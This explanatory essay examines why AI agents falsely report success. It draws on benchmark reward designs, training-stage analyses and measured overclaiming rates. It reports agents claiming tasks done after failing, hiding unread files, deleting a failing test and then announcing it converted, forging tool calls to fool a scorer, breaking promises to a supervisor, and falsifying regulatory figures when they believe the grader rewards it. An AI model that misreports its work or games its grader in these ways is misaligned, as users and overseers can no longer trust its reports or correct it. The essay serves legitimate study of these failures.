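Some tasks require neither a change to the database nor any particular text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that does nothing passes this task, along with 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks.

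An agent could also falsely tell this customer that it had cancelled the ticket and sent the refund. The database would be unchanged, so the score would still be 1. In principle, the false message could earn more than an honest refusal. If a refused customer keeps arguing and the agent gives in one time in five, the refusal earns 0.8 on average, while a false confirmation that ends the conversation earns 1. The report then affects the reward by changing how the customer reacts, although the program never evaluates what the agent claimed.

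Most of Advani's attempts came from the successor, τ²-bench. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists five possible criteria: the database comparison, the search for required text, tests of specific conditions in the final state, plain-language statements about the conversation, and a comparison of the agent's actions with the expected ones. Each task uses some of them. *SpeechGym* (2026), a system for training voice agents, uses the benchmark's evaluator unchanged as its reward and confirms that the score is the product of the chosen criteria, with no partial credit.

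The choice of criteria differs between releases, as *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents:

| Tasks | Version 0.2.0 (October 2025) | Version 1.0.0 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | database × required text | database × statements judged by a language model (112 tasks); database alone (2 tasks) |
| Airline | database × required text | unchanged |
| Telecom | conditions in the final state, plus expected actions in 20 of 114 tasks | unchanged |

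According to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, version 1.0.0 is τ³-bench. Only 40 of the 114 shop tasks in that version have statements for a language model to judge, such as that the agent confirmed the refund. In those tasks, the model now reads the conversation, but an attempt that leaves the database in the wrong state still fails, whatever the model's verdict. In the other 74 tasks, the database alone decides the score.

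A developer who trains on "the τ-bench reward" therefore has to specify the version and the task. In all these versions, a database mismatch in a shop or airline task makes the reward 0, so claiming success after such a failure does not increase the reward.

### Pools with both kinds of task

Developers also mix rewards by training one model on many kinds of task. For example, a test suite might grade bug fixes while a judge grades research reports. The test suite's reward is state-only, so it puts no pressure on the report on average, and any pressure to misreport comes from the judged tasks. Whether the agent also misreports its bug fixes depends on how much the two kinds of task have in common.

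Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use an approximation that makes this precise. Applied to reports, let $x_j$ be the log-odds that the model claims success after failing task $j$, which is the logarithm of the probability of a claim divided by the probability of an admission. One training step changes it by roughly

$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i \,\langle \nabla x_i, \nabla x_j \rangle$$

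$\eta$ is the learning rate and $P_i$ is how strongly the rewards on task $i$ push the model toward claiming success. The inner product is large if the same weight changes affect the report on both tasks. For state-graded tasks, $P_i$ averages zero. If $j$ is a bug fix, only the push from the judged tasks remains, scaled by the inner product.

This implies that habits carry over more when the two kinds of task look alike to the model, for instance when they use the same harness, instructions and format for the final message. If research tasks always end in a long essay and bug fixes in a two-line summary, the model can more easily learn a separate habit for each.

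Suppose that a tenth of the failures occur on judged tasks with a gain of 0.5, that the reference model claims success after 20% of failures, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. If the model learns separate habits for judged and state-graded tasks, the optimum is to claim success after 97% of failures on judged tasks and 20% on state-graded ones. If it can learn only one habit for both, the optimum is 29% everywhere, because the drift penalty on the state-graded tasks limits how far the shared habit moves. Without that penalty, nothing on the state-graded tasks would offset the gain on judged tasks, and even a few judged tasks could eventually change how the agent reports on everything.

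Bottman and Oblomkov tested the approximation on small models that had to decide whether a short Python program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even when the program was buggy, while answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also gave an input that exposed the bug. In one run, rewards for answering "correct" on correct programs made the model give the same answer on buggy ones. It identified 26% of buggy programs after ten steps of training on both kinds, compared with 92% after training on buggy programs alone.

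The effect also ran the other way when the reward for finding bugs was high. Two models that had recognized 80% and 74% of correct programs before training recognized only 45% and 52% after 100 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the inner products directly on a logic task. They found that, before reinforcement learning, an update on one class of problem moved the answers to the other class almost as much as the answers to its own class.

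This is good evidence that a rewarded answer can spread to cases where it is wrong, but the tasks were almost identical in form. The models had also learned to begin each answer with the verdict, which probably made the tasks overlap more than a research essay and a bug report would. The verdict was about a program someone else had written, not the model's own work.

Carry-over can extend further. Shi and colleagues found that training on unanswerable mathematics problems also led most of their models to decline factual questions. That habit was honest, but nothing in the gradient formula prevents a dishonest one from spreading in the same way.

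*Avalon-M1* (2026) provides less direct evidence from agents trained together on collective rewards. None of the rewards concerned alerting humans to danger, yet the agents almost stopped doing so in two of three test scenarios, which involved a takeover and a cyberattack. In the third, alerts fell and then recovered. One possible explanation in the paper is that training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside their group. However, these agents kept silent about others' plans, which is different from misreporting their own results.

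A developer could measure carry-over in reports directly by training two copies of an agent on the same pool and hiding one copy's closing messages from the judge. Only the test suite grades bug fixes, so if the other copy made more false claims about failed bug fixes, it would have learned the habit from the judged tasks.

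## Why reports lean toward success before any reward reads them

An agent can also start reinforcement learning with a habit of claiming success. Its *prior*, which is how it would report before that training, comes from pretraining, imitation and preference training.

Current agents' reporting errors seem to lean toward claiming success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' reports with what they had delivered. The evidence contradicted some reports that claimed completion, but none that admitted a partial failure. The agents they built also overclaimed. In 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered an agent, that agent reported outcomes that its own logs or the final state contradicted. But the builders had already finished training, so these results can't show which stage of training produced the tendency.

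### What it takes to undo a prior

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds the model started with. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the optimal rate of false claims gives

$$\log\frac{x^*}{1-x^*} = \log\frac{x_{\text{ref}}}{1-x_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{G}{\beta}$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the rate of false claims before training, $G$ is the gain from misreporting and $\beta$ is the weight of the drift penalty.

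Suppose a model claims success after 90% of its failures, which means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.2. A rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, or log-odds of about −2.9. Lowering the rate from 90% to 5% therefore takes a gain of about −5.1β, while a gain of zero leaves it at 90%.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the required gain is −0.51. If the grader accepts 30% of false claims, the developer can reach that figure with a penalty of about 1.2 for each claim it catches, or with a reward of 0.81 for each admission. A smaller penalty of 0.5 with a reward of 0.1 for admissions, which has a gain of −0.15, was enough for a model that started at 20%. It isn't nearly enough here:

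| False claims before training | Gain −0.51 | Gain −0.15 | Gain 0 | Gain 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 5% | 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 18% | 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 90% | 99% |

Without a drift penalty, any negative gain from false claims would eventually eliminate them, but developers stop training after a limited number of updates. If a single weight controls the rate of false claims, a model that starts at 90% needs about twice as many updates to reach 5% as one that starts at 20%. A model that starts at 99% needs about seven times as many as the one that starts at 20%, because it reports failure so rarely that the grader has few honest reports to reward.

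### Pretraining text

Most commit messages, tutorials and scientific papers probably describe work that succeeded. A developer whose fix doesn't work usually commits nothing, and few people write tutorials about methods that failed. A model trained to continue such text might therefore learn to write accounts of work that end in success. This is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect is large.

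Misreporting depends on how a text continues after a failure has appeared in it. Pretraining data also contains bug reports and forum questions, in which people describe at length what they tried and why it still doesn't work. Commit messages rarely appear next to the output of a failed test run, so they could teach a model what a summary of changes sounds like without teaching it to ignore a failure. An agent may then write in the style of a commit message when its harness prompts it for a summary of changes, but in the style of a bug report when it has just printed an error.

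One could test this by giving a base model, which has had only pretraining, transcripts of failed attempts and counting how often it ends them by claiming success. Asking for the ending in different formats would show how much the format matters.

The closest evidence is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at successive stages of training in three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, a user describes their background and opinions and asks the model to choose between two positions. The base models already sided with the user about 72% of the time (50% would be neutral).

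The pretraining text did not look sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that affected how sycophantic its answers were, and measured how strongly samples of training data activated it. Pretraining text scored lower than the data from any later training stage. Base models may agree with users simply because they continue documents, and a document that opens with someone's opinions tends to go on to express similar ones.

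An agent that has sounded confident throughout an attempt may also end it confidently. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, one agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method was scoring about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. To admit failure at the end, the agent would have had to contradict its running commentary.

### Only successes to imitate

Imitation can strengthen the lean toward reporting success even if every closing message in the training data is true. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 attempts from another model, of which 4,000 pass the tests. That model claims success after every pass and after 30% of its failures. The developer then discards the failed attempts, as Song and colleagues did for their bug-fixing agent.

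| Closing message | All attempts | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| True claim of success | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| False claim of success | 1,800 | 0 |
| Admission of failure | 4,200 | 0 |

The filter removes all 1,800 false claims of success, but also all 4,200 admissions of failure. The remaining data has no examples of what to write after a failure, so a model that always claims success fits it perfectly, as does a model that claims success only when the tests pass.

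How the model represents success and failure determines which of these it learns. As a very simple example, suppose the log-odds that it claims success are $a + bv$, where $v$ is 1 if the last test run passed and 0 if it failed. If $a$ and $b$ both start at zero, the model claims success half the time in either case. Every training example has $v = 1$, so each update raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. By the time the model claims success after 99% of passes, $a + b$ is about 4.6 and $a$ is about 2.3, so it also claims success after 91% of failures.

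If $v$ were −1 after a failure instead of 0, the log-odds would be $a - b$, which would stay at zero, so the rate would stay at 50%. In a real network, the result depends on how much of the machinery for writing a closing message is shared by both situations.

The developer could resolve the ambiguity by adding a few failed attempts that end in admissions. Adding 400 would bring them to only 9% of the data, but a model that always claims success would no longer fit it. Shi and colleagues got a large change in refusals from a similar share of unanswerable problems, though they used reinforcement learning. Adding failed attempts without checking their closing messages would be less useful, because 30% of those messages would teach the model to make false claims.

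Developers may want to keep failed attempts for other reasons. *Terminal-World* (2026), which describes a way to generate training tasks for command-line agents, reports that suppressing failed attempts hurt performance. Four language models reviewed 300 attempts that had failed the automatic check and, by majority vote, judged 68% of them complete. The check may have been too strict. But Advani found that language-model judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, so some of these attempts may only have sounded complete. It would be safest to keep the useful steps and rewrite the closing messages to match the final state.

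Successful attempts can also teach bad habits. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains a team of agents to analyse disasters from geographic data, notes that an attempt can succeed despite mistakes because later steps make up for them. Imitating such an attempt teaches the agent to tolerate the mistakes, so the developers replaced each wrong action with a corrected one. Imitation also teaches the agent to tolerate premature claims. If an agent twice announces that it has fixed the date parser but fixes it only on the third try, its transcript passes the filter for successful attempts with both false announcements still in it.

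These studies measured task performance, so the effect of filtering on reports remains a prediction. Results on sycophancy suggest that imitation matters a great deal. In all nine comparisons by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, models trained by imitation already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score before preference training that they had after it. Imitation did not always increase sycophancy, though. In a test where users dispute a correct answer, the base models gave in more often than the models trained by imitation.

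### What raters and reward models prefer

Preference training rewards a model according to how a person or a reward model rates the text of its answers, so the reward is report-dependent. This training comes before the reinforcement learning that teaches the agent to do tasks, and it may account for some of the agent's initial tendency to report success.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models pairs of identical answers, with a confidence score of 7 to 10 added to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers also compared two models before and after preference training, and found that both stated higher confidence in their answers afterward.

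Reward models could have learned this from people. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models sound assertive or uncertain. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in uncertain answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

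Assertiveness also correlated with raters' quality scores at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that sounding assertive caused the higher scores. In a separate part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other kind of error, including factual errors. A hurried rater might similarly penalize an admission that one test still fails, even though it isn't a refusal.

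Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive. The evidence came mainly from Llama 2 13B, which was trained on many human preferences and sounded more assertive than other models of the same quality.

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons of answers and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. However, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers had an advantage too.

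The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which the researchers had selected as the most convincing of 4,096 samples, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

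A sycophantic agent has a reason to overstate success only because people who assign a task usually hope to hear that it went well. If the user doubted its work, the agent would presumably report failure even when it had succeeded. When users told Claude 1.3 that they doubted its answer, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

### Newer evidence on preferences

More recent work suggests that human preferences have a weaker and less uniform effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how far answers agreed with users in three collections of human comparisons:

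| Collection | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Preferred answer agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers hired by Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. The collections differed more when the user was wrong. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, people on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

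If we leave out ties, the earlier formula for fitting a reward model gives the more agreeable answer a reward gain of log(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35, on the HH-RLHF figures. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would choose that answer 97% of the time, up from 50%. For Community Alignment, the gain would be 0.10 and the final rate 73%.

Measured effects are much smaller. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The effects may be smaller because real training stops well short of the optimum and because the answers people compare differ in many ways besides agreeableness.

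The largest late increase came during a different stage, OLMo 3's final reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when the model became 11.7 points more likely to side with users' opinions. If those rewards did not depend on the model's opinions, this habit would have grown without being rewarded, as code use did in the experiments with random rewards.

Language-model judges can also increase inappropriate agreement, depending on their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than when the judges' instructions suppressed those values. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

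### Optimism inherited from an earlier grader

If preference training and later reinforcement learning each reach their optimum, and each penalizes drift from the model it started with, their effects on the log-odds add up:

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \ell_0 + \frac{G_1}{\beta_1} + \frac{G_2}{\beta_2}$$

$\ell_0$ is the log-odds of a false claim after pretraining and imitation. $G_1$ and $\beta_1$ belong to preference training, and $G_2$ and $\beta_2$ to the later stage.

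Suppose the model starts at even odds of claiming success after a failure, and preference training has a gain of 0.22 with $\beta_1 = 0.1$. This adds 2.2 to the log-odds, so the model now claims success after 90% of failures. If the later reward depends only on the final state, $G_2$ is zero and the rate stays at 90%. A developer who inspected only the later reward would find nothing in it that favours false claims, because the bias came from the preference-training grader, which the developer stopped using before the agent ran any tests.

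That grader may have belonged to another company. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that leading models generated a sizeable part of the imitation data for the models they studied, and that those leading models had already gone through preference training. Their results therefore show that sycophancy is present before a model's own preference training, but they don't rule out that human preferences contributed to it.

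The harness can also make reports lean toward success. In the AppWorld data that Advani analysed, the same model families ran under both the designs that always declared success and those that sometimes declared failure, so training alone can't explain the difference.

### Failures the agent never noticed

Some false reports may come from an agent's mistaken belief that it succeeded, rather than from how it prefers to report. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. They then asked another copy of each model to review the finished code change and estimate the probability that it was correct.

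| Model | Changes that worked | Average estimate | Working change rated above a failed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column shows how often the reviewer gave a working change a higher estimate than a failed one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%. The reviewers seem to have missed most of the failures, because they rated working changes above failed ones only slightly more often than chance. If they had recognized the failures but inflated their estimates, they would still have rated the working changes higher.

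Missing the failures doesn't explain why the estimates were so high. A reviewer who couldn't tell which changes worked, but knew how hard the tasks were, would have given GPT-5.2-Codex a 35% chance of success every time, so the higher estimates were optimistic as well as uninformed.

Seeing finished work may add to this optimism. Claude Opus 4.5 gave attempts an average 17% chance of success when they were three-quarters complete, which was below the true rate, but 61% when it reviewed the finished changes. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty.

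The reviewers could read files but not run code. An agent that has seen its own tests fail has better evidence than they had, so the study applies more to subtle failures than to the date parser's failing February test.

Asking the reviewers to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed changes that they gave at least a 70% chance of working fell from 72% to 45%. One reviewer lowered its estimate for a one-line fix from 85% to 25% after finding that another part of the program would leave out the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, estimates fell by about the same amount for working and failed changes, so it got no better at telling them apart.

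Unnoticed failures can also produce the one-sided errors in *AgentSWE*. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed, and the agent's check is wrong 10% of the time, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The agent reports success if the check passes and tries again if it doesn't. It correctly reports success on 27% of attempts and falsely reports it on 7%, so about one in five of its reports is false. When the check wrongly rejects good work, the agent tries again instead of reporting a failure. All its false reports therefore claim success, even though its check has no bias.

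Other evidence is hard to explain by inattention. In OverclaimBench, where agents review large sets of files, Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent is unlikely to lose track of so many unread files. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that couldn't download a file they needed. Most did not tell the user that the download had failed, and many made up an answer that depended on the file's contents.

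*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception in agents, includes a case in which an agent misreported a failure it had clearly noticed. The agent correctly identified that it couldn't access a resource and that its security check was incomplete, then overstated what it had completed. Its instructions had urged it to proceed and report success, so the case doesn't show how often agents do this without such pressure.

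### Telling the two apart

Let $u$ be the probability that the agent misses a failure, and $r$ the probability that it claims success after noticing one. If it always claims success when it has missed the failure, the overall rate of false claims is

$$x = u + (1-u)\,r$$

The 36% rate that Advani found in customer-service tasks could mean that the agent misses 36% of failures and honestly reports the rest, or that it notices every failure and lies about 36% of them. Measuring $x$ alone can't distinguish these cases.

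One solution is to make the failure hard to miss. If the harness prints "1 of 40 tests failed: 29 February" just before the agent writes its report, $u$ should fall almost to zero, leaving only $r$. Suppose the rate of false claims then falls from 36% to 20%. This would imply that $r$ is 0.2 and that the agent originally missed 20% of failures, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. This assumes that the reminder doesn't also make the agent more honest, for example by suggesting that someone is checking.

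*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses this approach in 100 simulated tasks. Each task contains an explicit failure, such as a missing attachment or denied permission, so the scores reflect how agents report failures rather than whether they notice them. Some prompts are neutral, while others add pressure, for instance by stressing urgency or asking the agent to conceal the failure. The neutral and pressure prompts use different tasks, so a difference in reporting can't be attributed to the wording alone.

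In Advani's telecom tasks, the simulated user could check the state, and false success was rare. This is a rough natural comparison. A user who says that the phone still has no signal makes the failure hard to miss, but that user is also less likely to accept a false claim. The comparison therefore can't show whether the agent detected failures better or reported them more honestly.

*Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent's last step took effect. In the hardest cases, the written record included a claim of success whether or not the step had worked. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations still separated working steps from failed ones better than the models' own scores did. On tasks in a simulated online shop, the classifier separated them perfectly, while the models' scores ranked a working step above a failed one only 53% to 65% of the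 time.

The models therefore contained information about the failure, but this doesn't prove that they used it. A model could represent a failure without that representation ever influencing its report, so the division into "noticed" and "missed" may be too simple.

Data from real use seldom allows even a rough separation between agents that were wrong about their work and agents that hid a known failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 transcripts, counts both overstated certainty and concealed errors as "overselling success", so that category can include both kinds of agent.

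If a failed attempt looks exactly like a successful one to the agent, it has to report both in the same way, so penalties that cut its false claims of success to 5% would also cut its true claims to 5%. The developer would do better to reward the agent for finding the failure. A state-only reward may already do this, because an agent that discovers a failing test in time can still fix it.

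## What agents have learned about claiming success

Developers have trained today's released agents in most of these ways, but they rarely publish the rewards they used. Outsiders can still measure how often the agents misreport their work and whether the misreports change with the circumstances.

### How often released agents overclaim

Some tests of agents' honesty, such as *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, obstruct the task and check whether the agent hides the obstacle. Smyth and colleagues instead designed OverclaimBench so that an agent could finish every task. In each of its five scenarios, the agent reviews between 100 and 519 files and writes a one-page brief. For example, it might audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs. Even the largest set of files takes up only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take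 in at once) among the eight proprietary models, so a lack of room can't explain why an agent left files unread. The prompts don't encourage cheating, and they include a request for the agent to describe how it scoped its review.

The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. They ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent missed at least one file even by this lenient standard. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The agent falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. Four of the models show how much the pattern varies:

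| Model | Incomplete reviews out of 100 | Falsely claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews were misleading more often than those of Claude Opus 5, but mostly by omission, so a check for false statements alone would rank it the most honest of the 12 models. When a review was incomplete, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to hide it, at least within the Claude and GPT families.

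Each set of files also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while silently failing. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that had opened every file (32.4%). Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% otherwise. The false claim itself therefore doesn't cause the misses, but it takes away the user's reason to look again.

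Some false statements in these reports look more like carelessness than concealment. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off on it. When the model signed off, it restated the faulty step in corrected form, apparently without noticing the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. The model may have recalled a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

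Smyth and colleagues also told six of the models either to work alone or to use subagents, which are further copies that take on part of the work. With subagents, false claims of full coverage fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, because far more reviews were complete. But among incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. An agent that relies on its subagents' summaries may not know which files they skipped, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that delegation makes agents less honest.

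These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus and made them demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Serious cases seem to be much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 analysis by Transluce, which makes tools for studying AI agents, found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat. The figure was 0.1% in 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. In one SWE-chat session, an agent updating a project's integration tests deleted one it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick.

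The figures from Transluce and OverclaimBench measure different things. Transluce's language-model judge counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and the 1.8% is a share of all sessions, including those where nothing went wrong. If one session in ten contained a failure that the user needed to know about, the severe cases would make up 18% of those sessions, but the true share of sessions with such failures is unknown. Transluce also warns against comparing models on its data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

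### Why the rates don't reveal the cause

Even a perfectly measured rate of misreporting could come from very different kinds of training. Suppose a model misreports 80% of its failures, and that its last stage of training reached the optimum with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. The earlier formula gives the same result for each of these histories:

| Misreports before the last stage | Gain from misreporting in the last stage |
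|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 96% | −0.18 |

In the top row, training with the grader led the model to misreport. In the middle row, a state-only reward did not change the model's existing habit of misreporting. In the bottom row, the grader discouraged misreporting but did not eliminate it. All three models would get the same score on OverclaimBench.

Developers can sometimes say more than outsiders about why their models make false claims. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. For other models, outsiders have to infer the cause from behaviour. Changing the grader can help, since a fixed habit should respond differently from an attempt to please the grader.

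### Habit, apparent success or reward

The simplest account is that training has made certain closing sentences likely, and the agent writes them regardless of who will read them. This account doesn't require the model to have beliefs about graders or a wish to deceive. A habit would also explain why false claims of a complete review on OverclaimBench were about as common after very little reading as after a lot. An agent weighing the risk of getting caught would presumably make the false claim less often when it had read very little.

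Ryan Greenblatt gives a broader account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He suggests that agents pursue *apparent success*, meaning that they try to look as though they have done well on many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. He attributes most of this behaviour to a jumble of motivations that did well in training, combined with motivated reasoning, and does not think the agents have one coherent goal.

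This account covers not only closing messages but also choices about the work itself, which a habit of writing "done" would not explain. In Greenblatt's experience, agents tend to skip the parts of a task where failure is likely and completion is hard to verify, and then present a long list of what they have done. They are also reluctant to run end-to-end tests that might reveal a flaw. When they ask a subagent to review their work, they sometimes word the request in a way that produces a less critical review.

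One of his countermeasures shows how a harness can reward a false report. He let an agent stop only after it printed a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes printed the statement when it was false. The statement worked like the finish tool in DeepSWE, except that nothing checked the work afterward.

Greenblatt also found that when he asked agents whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. This suggests that the agents had the information, although a model can also discover an oversight by rereading its transcript. The admissions don't clearly favour any one account. An agent that ends with a confident summary out of habit might still answer a question accurately, and an agent that wants to look good has little to gain from lying when the user seems about to check.

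Greenblatt suspects the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where skipping a difficult part without saying so may have earned more reward than failing obviously. His evidence is anecdotal, and he acknowledges that his tasks are unusually difficult and often run for a long time without supervision. He also says he can't always tell a misaligned drive from a lack of ability.

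According to the third account, the agent is trying to satisfy its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The argument for this account is that a model can do well in many different training environments by working out what the current grader rewards, which requires less learning than a separate habit for each environment. More reinforcement learning should therefore produce more reward-seeking. A reward-seeker would also report failures honestly wherever it believed that honesty earned more reward, so its good behaviour in tests could be misleading.

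Some models reason openly about graders. Two o3 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) did so in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring this out. Smyth and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts had tested ways of tampering with the transcripts.

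Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training may never have separated doing the work from reporting it done. The main advantage of this explanation is that it works even if the grader couldn't be fooled, but it assumes that failures were rare in training. That seems unlikely for agents trained on difficult software bugs. DeepSWE's agent initially failed most of its test problems, so only claiming to have fixed a bug would usually have earned no reward. The explanation is more plausible for file reviews, if the reviews in training were short.

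It also concerns how the agent came to overclaim, so it is compatible with either a habit or a pursuit of apparent success. Those two accounts and reward-seeking make different predictions about an agent that has failed and is about to write its report:

| Account | If the agent learns that its grader rewards admissions | If the agent learns that a check will expose the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Still claims success | Still claims success |
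| Apparent success | Still claims success | Admits the failure or keeps working |
| Reward-seeking | Admits the failure | Admits the failure or keeps working |

A real agent may combine all three, and one model may differ from another.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A test that tells a model in the prompt what its grader rewards is a poor one, because the model may suspect a trap. Højmark and colleagues saw one model decide that a stated grader preference was a trap and side with OpenAI's leadership instead.

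They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if certain facts were true. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents describe what each party rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. It also matters that the two parties disagree, because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that its developers wanted the same thing. It would then look like a reward-seeker while trying to do what its developers intended.

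The researchers applied this method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular file-editing tool. It then has to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
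|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The two late copies had the same starting weights and the same task, so a fixed habit can't explain why they behaved so differently. A general wish to look successful doesn't explain it well either, because completing the task looked equally impressive in both cases. This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint was seeking reward. When the grader's criteria conflicted with what the leadership wanted, the model usually did what it believed would satisfy the grader.

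Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behavior little, but learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a lot. The model may have already believed that graders reward completion, or it may have had a habit of completing tasks no matter what, which it dropped only when it had a clear reason to. The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so many documents about honesty made the model more honest in general.

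A second test comes closer to misreporting an outcome than the broken-promise test does. In it, the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies figures in regulatory reports. Again, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, while the early checkpoint's depended on it only slightly.

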